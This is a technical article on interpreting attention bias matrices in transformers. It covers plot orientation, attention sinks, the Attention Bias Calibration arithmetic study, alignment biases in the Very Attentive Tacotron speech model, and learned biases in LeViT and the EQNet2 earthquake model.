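row 1 at the top        row 1 at the bottom

1   .  .  .  #          4   #  .  .  .
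2   .  .  #  .          3   .  #  .  .
3   .  #  .  .          2   .  .  #  .
4   #  .  .  .          1   .  .  .  #
```

The version on the right looks like copying. UvA DL Notebooks plot their reversal head with this setting, so its anti-diagonal runs from the upper left to the lower right. Even experienced users can easily make such mistakes. In *please document imshow axes order*, Becker (2019) reported losing a good deal of debugging time to imshow's orientation. Captions do not always help, since Instituto Superior Técnico's *practical 10 solutions*, a set of course answers, describes the attention of a model that reads its input in reverse order as having a "diagonal structure".

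Swapping the axes turns a vertical line into a horizontal one, which a reader might dismiss because horizontal bands in a correctly oriented bias matrix have no effect on attention. A diagonal stays diagonal, but its offset changes sign. An anti-diagonal looks the same. The speech-model script *plotting utils* puts decoder steps along the bottom and encoder steps up the side, with the first encoder step at the bottom. Reading the input in order then produces a line that rises from left to right, which would mean reversal in the grids above. If the plot shows attention weights, a reader can identify the orientation by checking whether the rows or the columns sum to 1, since the weights for each query must do so.

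Start tokens and counting conventions change the constants:

| Change | j − i | i + j | j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token added before the input | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Extra row added before the first output step | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Counting from 0 instead of 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Row labels can cause a similar error. At each step, the decoder receives the token it has just written and produces the next one. Some plots label each row with the token received, not the token produced. In the addition example, the row labelled "1" would then show the step that produces the 7, with high values at positions 3 and 8. A reader who mistook the label for the output would conclude that the model computed 1 from 2 and 4.

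The panel's shape affects the slope of the lines. With square cells, diagonals and anti-diagonals run at 45 degrees even if the matrix is rectangular. If the software stretches a matrix of 4 rows and 9 columns into a square panel, each cell is 2.25 times as tall as it is wide, and the lines steepen to 66 degrees. A line from corner to corner of that panel is not a diagonal in the sense of j − i = c, because it moves eight columns over three rows. *plotting utils* uses this stretching (`aspect='auto'`). It is safer to read the equation from the array indices and to test the plotting code once on a matrix with a single high value in a known cell.

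### Vertical lines as attention sinks

A vertical line may also indicate an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention from most queries, often without contributing useful information. Sinks are common in language models. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, the first token receives the most attention in 98 per cent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

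The usual explanation is that a head has to place its attention somewhere even if no key is relevant. It can keep its output small by attending to a key whose value vector is close to zero. If 95 per cent of the attention goes to such a key, the other keys contribute only a twentieth of what they would if they received all of it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation with an experiment that gave each head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the new key.

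Not all sinks are empty, however. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call a vertical stripe "computationally ambiguous" and distinguish two cases. In a no-op, the sink's value is close to zero and the head adds almost nothing. In a broadcast, the value is of normal size and the head sends the same information to many positions. The size of the value vector distinguishes them. If a sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the sink's value v must satisfy

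‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV)/(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and V = 1, the limit is 0.063. A head that attends this strongly to one key can produce a negligible output only if that key's value is very small.

Fesser and colleagues found both types in DINOv2-G, a large image model. The no-op sinks were mostly in early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal size. The broadcast sinks were mostly in deeper layers. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero changed little, but giving it an ordinary one disrupted the model's representations. Removing the broadcast sinks' contribution had a clear effect. A bias plot contains no value vectors, so it cannot distinguish the two types.

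Some sinks depend more on the token than on its position. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) moved the start token from position 0 to position 8 in two language models. In the head with the strongest sink, average attention to position 8 was then 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B, so the sink had moved with the token. However, one Llama head still gave position 0 an average of 0.59. Averaging over ordinary inputs would not show whether a sink depends on the token or the position, because the start token always comes first. For GPT-2, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the first-token sink partly to the position encoding, and concludes that other architectures must produce sinks in other ways.

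Sinks can be in any column. In the image generator SD3, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the first position was the strongest sink less than 0.1 per cent of the time. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* shows that image classifiers also develop near-vertical lines in their deeper layers.

In cross-attention, the sink may be at the end of the input. Mutisya and Mugane (2026) measured attention in NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, as it translated 1,000 English sentences into each of four African languages (*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*). The end-of-sentence token received 78 to 87 per cent of the attention, and ordinary words received 9 to 17 per cent. After they removed special tokens, language tags and punctuation and rescaled the remaining weights, a diagonal band appeared, which shows that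 the model reads the source roughly in order. The band describes only the small share of attention that goes to words.

Removing a sink can change a plot greatly without changing the model's behaviour much. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) removed sinks on image tokens from models that answer questions about pictures. In the models with full attention, the attention moved to a sink in the text instead of the relevant part of the image, and the answers stayed nearly the same.

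In the multiplication example, a vertical line at position 6 is probably not an empty sink, since every step needs the digit there. A line at position 5, the multiplication sign, is more likely to be one. In a model that only multiplies, the sign is the same in every problem, so it provides no information about the answer. The line could still be useful if the encoder copied information from the digits to that position. Comparing the value vectors at position 5 across many problems would help settle the question. If they are close to zero, the line is a no-op sink. If they vary with the digits, the position holds information that the decoder could use.

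## The arithmetic study that plotted one cross-attention bias per head

In 2023, Duan and colleagues trained transformers on addition and single-digit multiplication and plotted a cross-attention bias matrix for each head. They revised the paper in 2024 and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that year as *Attention Bias as an Inductive Bias*. The plots contain the anti-diagonal and vertical lines that the two tasks require. However, Duan and colleagues built the matrices by searching for lines, to help transformers handle longer numbers than those in training, and this affects how much readers can infer from the plots about what the heads had learned.

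### Models that fail beyond six digits

The study covers four tasks: adding 1 to a number (the successor function), adding two numbers, multiplying a number by a single digit, and parity. In the parity task, the model reads a string of binary digits and writes, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

All models have one encoder layer and six decoder layers, with eight heads per layer. Each digit is a token, leading zeros pad the operands to a fixed length, and the model writes its answer lowest digit first. Duan and colleagues drew the training numbers at random from 0 to 2²⁰, or just over a million, so most have six digits and fewer than 5 per cent have seven. They tested each model on up to 10,000 random numbers of each length and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. They considered a model successful if it reached at least 99 per cent accuracy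 at ten times the training length.

The plain transformer was perfect on six-digit addition, multiplication and successor problems, but got every ten-digit problem wrong. Switching to rotary encoding made no difference. ALiBi did worse, with accuracy falling to nearly zero beyond three or four digits. This may be because ALiBi favours nearby positions, whereas these tasks need attention along anti-diagonals.

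To find the cause, Duan and colleagues plotted the attention of one head in the last decoder layer as the model solved successor and addition problems. The head attended to the right positions in problems up to the training length but not in longer ones, where accuracy also collapsed. The model could evidently combine digits but seemed unable to find the right ones in longer problems.

### Windows built by hand

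They first tested this idea with their hand-built biases, which limit attention to a narrow window around the digits needed at each step. In the decoder's self-attention, a similar window covers the current position and the one before it, so the model can still pass a carry from step to step. For tasks with two operands, they used the interleaved inputs, which place each pair of digits together.

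On the successor and parity tasks, the window was enough for 100 per cent accuracy at every length tested. Parity is hard for transformers, and earlier studies had achieved only about 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. One reason, according to a theoretical result, is that changing one input symbol can change a standard transformer's output only by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length. A fixed window avoids this because each step depends on the same small number of tokens however long the input is.

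The tasks with two operands also needed a change to the position encoding. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with the window in place:

| Position encoding | Addition, 10 digits | Addition, 50 digits | Multiplication, 10 digits | Multiplication, 50 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sines and cosines | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Cyclic, period 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| None | 99.81 | 99.35 | 99.63 | 98.31 |

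Cyclic encoding numbers the positions 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on, so long inputs never contain an unfamiliar position number. With ordinary sine and cosine encoding, the model failed on ten-digit addition even though the window admitted the same tokens. Access to the right positions is therefore not enough. The model must also process the vectors at those positions, and position encodings that were absent from training can interfere with that.

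### Attention Bias Calibration step by step

Researchers can build windows by hand only if they already know the algorithm. Attention Bias Calibration (ABC) instead derives the biases from a model that has learned to solve short problems reliably. The procedure for each head is as follows.

1. Run the trained model on a random subset of its training problems and record the head's scores in the last decoder layer before softmax. Average them over the K problems to get one matrix, Ā_ij = (1/K) Σ_k A^k_ij.
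2. Average Ā along every diagonal, anti-diagonal and vertical line. A line l that contains |l| cells gets the value d_l = (1/|l|) Σ Ā_ij, where the sum runs over its cells.
3. Subtract the largest of these averages, d_max, so that the strongest line has the value 0 and weaker ones are negative.
4. Apply a drop-off, which keeps d_l − d_max if it exceeds a threshold and replaces it with minus infinity otherwise.
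5. Extend the surviving lines into a larger matrix, sized for longer problems. Cells on lines that do not exist in the small matrix get minus infinity.
6. Merge the three directions by giving each cell the largest of its three values. If only minus infinity remains in the whole matrix, fill it with zeros.
7. Train another model on the same short problems, with the finished matrices added to its attention scores.

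The threshold in step 4 is κσ + μ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the line averages. An earlier version of the paper set κ to 2, while the 2024 revision uses 4.5 for cross-attention and 0.87 for self-attention.

Consider a head that adds 1 to three-digit numbers, and suppose its average score is −1 on the main anti-diagonal and −5 elsewhere:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
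| Query 1 | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| Query 2 | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Query 3 | −1 | −5 | −5 |

For the anti-diagonals alone, the line averages have a mean of −4.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so the threshold with κ = 2 is −1.

| Anti-diagonal i + j | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line average d_l | −5 | −5 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| After subtracting d_max | −4 | −4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| After the drop-off | −∞ | −∞ | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

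Only the line needed for the task remains. For five-digit numbers, ABC moves it from i + j = 4 to i + j = 6, where it should be.

If ABC searched only the diagonals, its matrix would have one number per offset, much like a relative position bias. Duan and colleagues point out this similarity. ABC differs mainly in that it calculates its numbers from a trained model instead of learning them during training, and it also looks for lines in two other directions.

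The drop-off makes this bias much more restrictive than most relative biases, because a head with any surviving lines can attend only to cells on those lines.

### What the plots contain

The published figures show the cross-attention biases for addition and multiplication, with eight panels for each task. Each panel has its own colour scale, and an all-zero matrix appears black. Duan and colleagues left out the self-attention biases because they considered cross-attention, where the decoder reads the problem, more meaningful, so the plots do not show how the decoder carries information from one output digit to the next.

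For addition, the lines are anti-diagonal, as expected with reversed answers. Heads 1, 4 and 7 attend to the first number and the other five to the second. For multiplication, most heads attend to the long number and the multiplication sign, while head 4 attends to the single digit. Heads 1, 3 and 7 also have vertical lines, and head 5 is blank. The authors call this "a clear division of labor among the heads".

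The retrained models handled much longer problems than the plain ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent by number of digits:

| Task | Model | 6 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Plain | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | ABC | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Multiplication by one digit | Plain | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplication by one digit | ABC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Successor | Plain | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
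| Successor | ABC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For comparison, Duan and colleagues cite results from an earlier addition model with relative position encoding, which scored 99.9 per cent at 10 digits, 97.2 at 15 and 21.3 at 20. ABC could not solve parity because the plain transformer never learned even short parity problems, so there was no successful attention pattern to extract.

### How much of the pattern comes from the search

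ABC can produce only two kinds of matrix, one made of lines in the three chosen directions and one that is blank. The procedure makes the lines straight, gives each line a constant value and leaves the background empty. A plot of Ā, before any averaging along lines, would show how closely the head's own scores followed those lines.

As an extreme example of how misleading this can be, suppose the average scores in a matrix of 4 rows and 9 columns are all 0 except for an 8 at row 2, column 5. The diagonal, anti-diagonal and vertical line through that cell each have four cells and so average 2, while all other lines average 0. With a suitable threshold, ABC turns this one high cell into three lines that cross the whole matrix.

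Short lines near the corners cause a similar problem. In the three-digit example, the diagonal j − i = 2 contains only the top-right cell, and its average is −1, the same as the real anti-diagonal's. If the drop-off doesn't remove it, the extension step turns that cell into a full diagonal in the larger matrix.

The directions and positions of the lines still come from the trained model's scores. The search would have accepted a diagonal as readily as an anti-diagonal, and it did not favor either operand for any head. The plots of ordinary attention for the successor and addition tasks also show the expected pattern without any search, although they cover only one head. The claim that each head has a single role is less well supported. A head could have a strong line on the first number and a slightly weaker one on the second, and the drop-off might remove the weaker line entirely.

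### Constants and the drop-off

The drop-off, at least as printed, computes its threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the line averages before the subtraction in step 3. It then applies that threshold to the values after the subtraction, none of which is above zero. This is a problem because adding a constant to every score, which has no effect on attention, leaves d_l − d_max unchanged but shifts μ and therefore the threshold.

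Here is what happens to the anti-diagonals of the three-digit example, again with κ = 2:

| Constant added to every score | Threshold | Anti-diagonals kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | i + j = 4 |
| 10 | 9 | none |
| −10 | −11 | all five |

The three heads in this table attend identically, but ABC would give the first a clean line, the second no line and the third a line everywhere.

The printed rule keeps even the strongest line only if the threshold is below zero. The blank matrix for head 5 in multiplication might therefore mean either that the head had no pattern or that its scores were high on average. Duan and colleagues attribute blank matrices to low variance, but in the printed formula a smaller σ lowers the threshold, which makes lines easier to keep.

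The published steps also don't include row-centring, so constants that differ between rows can distort the line averages. Suppose the average scores in a 3 × 3 matrix are 6 throughout the bottom row and 0 in the other two rows. Every query attends equally to all keys, but the averages along the anti-diagonals are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the strongest "line" is the single cell in the bottom-right corner.

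Row-centring would remove this error, but it would also bring μ close to zero. The threshold would then usually be positive, and the printed drop-off would discard every line. A better rule would calculate μ and σ after the subtraction, so that adding a constant to the whole matrix would not change the threshold. With κ = 4.5, though, that rule would need at least 22 lines for even one to be kept, because one value among n can be at most √(n − 1) standard deviations above their mean.

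These difficulties suggest the program may differ from the formula. The study's code is in shaoxiongduan's GitHub repository. Anyone reproducing the figures should check there which values the program compares with the threshold.

### Where the lines go in longer problems

According to a footnote in the paper, when ABC extends anti-diagonals, it first moves the small matrix right until its top-right corner aligns with that of the large one. Each anti-diagonal then keeps its distance from the end of the input. The footnote gives the shift as N − n + 1 columns, where n and N are the small and large widths, but aligning the corners takes N − n. A second question for the code is which shift it uses.

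This is correct for the second number in an addition problem, which always comes at the end, but not for the first. In 0123+0748, the two lines are i + j = 5 and i + j = 10. With six-digit numbers, the input grows from 9 tokens to 13, so both lines move four columns to the right, to i + j = 9 and i + j = 14. The second line is in the right place, but the first should be at i + j = 7. At step 1, a head with the misplaced line would attend to position 8, the first digit of the second number, instead of position 6, the last digit of the first number. Going from 6 digits to 60 would put the first line 54 columns too far to the right.

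Vertical lines have the opposite problem because the printed algorithm keeps them at a fixed distance from the start of the input. In 0123*6, the single digit is at position 6. If the long number has six digits instead of four, the single digit moves to position 8, but the line stays at position 6, which now holds the last digit of the long number.

These placements are hard to reconcile with accuracies of 99.8 and 100 per cent at 60 digits. If the extended biases blocked the digits the decoder needed, the encoder would have to copy those digits' values to positions the heads could still reach. A simpler explanation is that the code places the lines differently from the printed algorithm, perhaps by treating each operand separately. Until someone checks, the plots for longer inputs are best read as the output of the code, not of the algorithm.

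### What retraining establishes

The accuracy results do not depend on how well the paper describes the program. ABC used only short problems to extract the biases and retrain the model. Biases taken from six-digit attention and extended by the program's rule were enough for a transformer to learn addition that generalizes to 60 digits. Together with the results from the hand-built windows, this is strong evidence that finding the right digits was a major obstacle for the plain model. Retraining took between a hundredth and a tenth of the original training time.

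The results are weaker evidence about the original model, which the biases came from. The retrained model has to use the lines because a bias of minus infinity blocks everything else in those heads. Its success shows that the lines are enough for the task, but the original model might also have relied on weaker patterns that the drop-off removed. Testing this would require altering the original model's attention and measuring how its answers change.

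The comparison is also complicated because ABC takes biases from only the last decoder layer, which has eight of the plain model's 48 cross-attention heads. The retrained model uses these eight matrices in all six layers. A plot that shows head 4 attending to the single digit therefore describes head 4 in the last layer of the original model. The retrained model has that bias in head 4 of every layer because the researchers put it there. Head numbers have no shared meaning across layers, so head 4 in the original model's first layer could have done something different. Duan and colleagues suggest that separate biases for each layer might work better on more complex tasks.

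The test problems also leave long carries largely untested. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, point to an earlier neural network that did well on random binary additions but failed on long carries and on certain highly regular inputs. In decimal addition, a pair of digits passes on an incoming carry only if the digits sum to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. On average, 10,000 random 60-digit problems would contain fewer than one carry that crosses six such pairs in a row. A model that has learned the step-by-step rule should handle such carries, but accuracy on random numbers cannot confirm that it does. Adding 1 to a number made entirely of 9s would be a simple extra test.

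### Later routes to longer arithmetic

ABC restricts which positions a head can attend to. Most later work on transformers changes how the model labels positions or how it writes out the calculation. *Position Coupling* (2024), which still described longer addition as difficult for transformers, introduced a scheme that gives digits of the same significance the same position number. The units digits of both operands and of the answer share one number, the tens digits share the next, and so on. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, independently developed a similar method that encodes each digit's position within its own number.

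These labels solve the problem that ABC's extension step has with the first operand. In an addition grid, the pairs of answer and operand digits with matching labels form the two anti-diagonals. The labels match however long the numbers are, so the model does not need to compute where the lines should move. During training, the labels start from a random number each time, so the model also trains on the higher labels that longer problems need.

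In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) combined this scheme with a scratchpad, where the model writes down a running total after adding each number. A second set of labels indicates which number to add next. They trained six-layer models on sums of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. The models reached a median accuracy of at least 90 per cent on sums of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. Models with the same scratchpad but other ways of handling position failed completely on sums of 13 numbers with 13 digits each.

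Like the hand-built windows of Duan and colleagues, the scratchpad limits each step to a fixed number of relevant tokens, but it does so by changing what the model writes instead of blocking the rest of the input. Cho and colleagues also extended the method to multiplication with two long operands, a task that Duan and colleagues had left unsolved. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, their models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 with a median accuracy of at least 78.55 per cent.

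According to Papazov and colleagues, scratchpads, position encodings and special input formats have allowed transformers to handle operands two to seven times as long as those in training. ABC extends this to ten times, but it depends on biases tailored to each task.

The largest gains have come from models without attention. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba and LSTM models to add numbers using an external tool. These models process a sequence step by step and keep a running memory. After training on demonstrations with up to 5 digits, they added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Without the tool, or without written intermediate steps, they showed little or no improvement on longer problems.

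Papazov and colleagues went further in November 2026 with small networks that carry out the schoolbook method on a grid. At each step, a network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell. They trained a network on 250 worked examples of decimal addition with at most three digits per number, showing it every symbol and movement. It then added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest they tested, including numbers that repeat a single digit. They also extracted a finite set of rules from the trained networks and proved that these rules perform the same steps as the method in the examples. Because the network outputs each movement, a researcher can see which digit it reads at each step without averaging scores or searching for lines.

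## Biases learned by training in speech and image models

Duan and colleagues calculated their bias matrices from a trained model's attention. Most models with biases instead learn them by gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter in small steps to reduce the model's errors. No procedure searches for lines during this training, but the biases' starting values or the way the model stores distances can still produce a line or peak in the plot. Both affect the plots of Very Attentive Tacotron, the speech model that Battenberg and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on T5.

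### A zero point that moves with the speech

The encoder of Very Attentive Tacotron takes text as phonemes (speech sounds) and outputs one vector for every two phonemes. The decoder generates speech in steps of a fortieth of a second. Speech follows the order of the text, so cross-attention should move steadily through the encoder's outputs.

A T5-style bias cannot guide this movement because each decoder step i covers a fraction of a second, while each encoder position j covers a pair of phonemes. If the speech advances by a quarter of an encoder position per decoder step, step 40 corresponds to position 10 and step 200 to position 50. The offset j − i for the text being spoken is therefore −30 at step 40 and −150 at step 200. A pause or a change of speed would shift the offset again.

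Battenberg and colleagues therefore have the decoder compute an alignment position p_i, a real number that estimates how far through the encoder's outputs the speech has got at step i. The bias depends on the distance from that point:

s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d + β(p_i − j)

Here β is a learned function of distance. Each head in each layer has its own β, but all heads share the same p_i. If p_i is 50, encoder position 50 is at distance 0 and position 52 is at distance −2, whatever the value of i.

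A small recurrent network, which processes the steps one at a time and keeps a memory, produces the alignment position. At each step it computes a number x, and the model moves the alignment forward by ln(1 + e^x), which is always positive, so the alignment never moves back. At the start of training, x is about −1.25, so the alignment advances by 0.25 per step.

The training data do not include the correct alignment. The model has to learn p_i from the errors in its speech, and this works only if the bias changes gradually as p_i changes. T5's lookup rounds each distance to one of its stored numbers, so a small change in p_i usually has no effect. Very Attentive Tacotron interpolates between neighbouring numbers instead. For cross-attention, the index η of a distance d is

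- η = d, if d is between 0 and 8
- η = 8 + 7·log(d/8)/log(8), if d is between 8 and 64
- η = 15, if d is 64 or more

Negative distances use a separate set of stored numbers in the same way. If η lies between the whole numbers m and m + 1, the bias is

β(d) = b_m + (η − m)(b_(m+1) − b_m)

At a distance of 2.3, for example, the bias is 0.7b₂ + 0.3b₃. Increasing p_i by 0.1 changes the bias by 0.1(b₃ − b₂), and gradient descent uses this slope to determine which way to move the alignment. Beyond a distance of 64, the model also subtracts 1 for each additional position. The designers fixed this penalty, and it doesn't appear in a plot of the stored numbers.

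The comparison model had no position biases in its cross-attention. Both models were trained on recordings of up to 9.6 seconds, and listeners rated their speech as about equally natural. But on a test set for one voice, a speech recogniser's transcripts had a character error rate of 10.2 per cent for the comparison model and 3.3 per cent for Very Attentive Tacotron. The comparison model made mistakes in 14 of 27 phrases with repeated words, once saying a word 52 times instead of 9. Very Attentive Tacotron made no mistakes in these phrases, and it still worked on texts that take about 90 seconds to read.

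Another way to supply the zero point is to measure progress through both sequences on a common scale. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (Arata and Kurihara, 2026) uses a method from *VoiceStar* (2025) that numbers both the text and the speech from 0 to 2,000, so the midpoint of each is 1,000. The method needs a target length for the speech before generation begins, and it doesn't adjust to pauses as a learned alignment can. It also uses rotary encoding, so there is no bias table to plot. *VoiceStar* instead plots cross-attention after setting all text and speech embeddings to unit vectors, to show only the effect of the architecture and position encoding.

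### What the speech model's heads learned

Battenberg and colleagues plot the stored numbers for every layer as a colour map with one row per head and one column per index. They exponentiate the values and sort the rows by kurtosis, a measure of how peaked each row is. The row order therefore doesn't follow head numbers, and the third row in one layer doesn't correspond to the third row in the next.

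The recurrent network has four attention heads of its own, whose scores consist only of the bias β(p_i − j). Because they have no content term, their actual attention weights are the softmax of the bias, unlike those of any other head in the model. All four put most of their weight on the current alignment position and the one after it. Battenberg and colleagues suggest that this is enough because the network mainly has to determine whether to move forward.

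The decoder's six main cross-attention layers have 16 heads each and include a content term. Most of the bias weight is around distance 0, but some heads keep it in a narrow range while others spread it as far as 64 encoder positions. Several heads, especially in the first layer, have a peak to one side of zero or separate lobes ahead of or behind it. Battenberg and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the model benefits from more than the text at the current position.

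The direction of these lobes needs checking because the plots may use the opposite sign from the printed formula. The formula gives a positive distance for text that the model has already spoken. In the decoder's self-attention, i − j is also positive for earlier positions, but the paper describes those distances as negative. Readers can check the sign in the public code, which uses Google's SequenceLayers library, according to *SequenceLayers* (2025).

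The position of zero is also partly arbitrary. Adding 1 to every p_i and shifting every head's β by 1 in the same direction would leave the attention unchanged, apart from the effects of the stored numbers' limited precision. The difference between two heads' peaks is therefore meaningful, but a single peak's distance from zero partly reflects where training happened to place the alignment.

### Comparing the biases with their starting values

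Before training, every cross-attention head had the same bias, the logarithm of a Gaussian centred on distance 0 with a standard deviation of 15, so each exponentiated plot started as a bell curve. Battenberg and colleagues found that this helped the model learn a meaningful alignment. Because every head started with a broad peak at zero, such a peak in the final plot is weak evidence of learning. Narrow peaks, shifted peaks and lobes are better evidence.

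The plots of the main cross-attention layers show the starting values above the learned ones, so readers can compare them. To see why this matters, suppose the 15 refers to index numbers, and consider two invented heads:

| Exponentiated bias | Index 0 | Index ±5 | Index ±10 | Index ±15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads before training | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Head A after training | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
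| Head A, after ÷ before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head B after training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head B, after ÷ before | 1 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.65 |

Training did not change head A, but it removed head B's initial preference for nearby text. The final plot alone is misleading because head A seems to have learned a broad focus and head B nothing. Plotting the ratio, or the difference between the raw biases, shows directly what training changed.

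The paper doesn't specify whether the 15 is measured in index numbers or encoder positions. If it is in encoder positions, the bias at distance 64 starts at −9.1 instead of −0.5, and training would have to raise it a lot for a head to attend that far. Index numbers seem more likely, because Battenberg and colleagues added the penalty beyond distance 64 so that they could start with wider curves. The panel of starting values would show which is right, since it would be fairly even with index numbers and almost empty at both ends with encoder positions.

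The self-attention biases started from random values, so any regular shape in them must have come from training. The heads in the text encoder developed lobes at several scales, and some favour the longest distances. In the decoder, some heads attend mostly to the most recent speech, and others attend to steps 128 or more back. These plots are stronger evidence than the broad peaks in cross-attention that training produces distinct kinds of head.

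### From columns to distances in the text

Each column in the cross-attention plots stands for an index, and the index grows more slowly than the distance:

| Index | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder positions | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 48 | 64 |
| Phonemes (approx.) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 29 | 52 | 95 | 128 |

A lobe from index 2 to index 4 covers 2 encoder positions, but an equally wide lobe from index 12 to index 14 covers about 21. A peak that looks symmetrical around index 12 covers more positions on its outer side. Replotting β against distance removes this distortion.

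Even then, a row is not yet a bias matrix. To get one, the reader has to choose an utterance and place the row's zero at p_i for every decoder step. Here is a short invented utterance, in which `#` marks the key nearest to the alignment position and `o` marks the key after it:

```
decoder step    p_i        key 1   2   3   4   5

     1          1.0            #   o   .   .   .
     2          1.2            #   o   .   .   .
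     3          1.9            .   #   o   .   .
     4          2.1            .   #   o   .   .
     5          2.2            .   #   o   .   .
     6          3.0            .   .   #   o   .
     7          4.1            .   .   .   #   o
```

A head that peaks at zero follows the `#` cells, and one that peaks one position ahead follows the `o` cells. Both bands run roughly diagonally but drop almost vertically when the speech slows down. At the model's starting rate of 0.25 positions per step, a band drops four rows for every column. Averaging along lines of constant j − i would blur these bands, so any averaging should group cells by p_i − j.

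The path also changes from one utterance to the next. Battenberg and colleagues show that the same sentence can have different alignments because the model samples its speech at random. The matrix therefore varies between utterances, even though it is built from a learned row that is the same for every input.

Battenberg and colleagues avoided untrained entries by using one shared number for all distances beyond a point well within the training lengths. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did have untrained entries in *Exploring Length Generalization For Transformer-based Speech Enhancement*. They trained models to remove noise from one-second recordings, which contain about 62 time frames, so T5's numbers for distances of 64 and above had no effect during training. In a 20-second recording, about nine in ten pairs of frames are that far apart.

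| Position method | Quality score, 1 second | Quality score, 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 2.34 |
| T5 biases | 2.70 | 2.25 |
| One learned slope per head | 2.71 | 2.72 |

These scores are for models that predict the clean sound spectrum, and they use PESQ, a measure of speech quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. The T5 biases helped on short recordings and hurt on long ones. The untrained numbers are a likely reason, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this. With the third method, the bias is a single number times the distance |i − j|, so training on short distances also sets the bias for long ones. A plot would add little here, since the sign of that number already shows whether the head favours nearby frames (negative) or distant ones (positive).

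### Two-dimensional maps in LeViT

In *LeViT*, Graham, El-Nouby and colleagues (2021) plotted the biases learned by an image classifier. LeViT processes an image as a grid of patches, which shrinks from 14 × 14 to 7 × 7 and then to 4 × 4 in later layers. The bias between two patches depends on the horizontal and vertical distances between them, |x − x′| and |y − y′|. Each head on the 7 × 7 grid therefore learns 49 biases, which form a 7 × 7 map with the query in the upper-left corner.

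Unlike Swin's, LeViT's attention biases do not distinguish left from right or up from down. Graham and colleagues chose this design to encourage the model to treat mirrored images alike. A LeViT head can learn a higher bias for horizontal neighbours than for vertical ones, but its biases for the left and right neighbours are always equal. Reflecting the map across both axes gives the full pattern around a query, and the symmetry of that pattern comes from the design.

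The plotted values run from −20 to 7. A bias of −20 multiplies a key's relative weight by about two billionths, so the content term would rarely offset it. Some heads have nearly uniform maps, while others favour nearby patches. In the first block of the 7 × 7 stage, one head favours the patches directly above and below the query, and another those to its left and right. The architecture allows but does not impose these directional preferences.

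One head in the fourth block of the same stage has a pattern that repeats every two patches. Graham and colleagues suggest that this "may be due to" the next block, which shrinks the grid by keeping only every second patch in each direction as a query. If the high values are at even distances, the patches that remain would gather information mainly from one another. But the shrinking block uses all patches as keys and values, so it can still draw on the others. The explanation would be more convincing if similar heads appeared just before the grid's other reduction but not in the final stage, where no reduction follows.

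Regular patterns can also appear where a bias has little effect. *Attention Needs to Focus* reports periodic fluctuations in the learned biases of language models that also use rotary encoding. The fluctuations appear beyond a distance of about 20 tokens. According to the paper, attention at that distance is too weak for the model to learn a useful bias. Interpreting a repeating pattern as something useful the model has learned therefore requires independent evidence, such as a known feature of the task that would explain it.

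In a small version of LeViT, replacing the biases with position vectors added at the input lowered accuracy from 71.9 to 70.4 per cent. The biases therefore help, but this comparison does not show whether the directional or repeating heads contribute to the higher accuracy.

### Checking a learned pattern against physics

*Event-Centric Earthquake Monitoring with a Multi-Station Transformer* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) introduces EQNet2, an earthquake detection model whose biases can be compared with a physical quantity. The model analyses ground vibrations from many stations together and divides each station's recording into short segments. Instead of using a table of distances, a small neural network in each block learns to calculate the bias between two segments from the time between them and the relative location of their stations.

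The plots show time difference on the horizontal axis and distance between stations on the vertical axis. In the early layers, high biases are mostly between segments from the same station or nearby ones. In later layers, they extend to more distant stations, and the plots for some heads have slanted bands. The slopes of some bands correspond to speeds of about 6 to 8 kilometres per second, which Wang and Zhu consider plausible for seismic waves travelling between stations. For stations 100 kilometres apart, such a band lies at a time difference of roughly 12 to 17 seconds.

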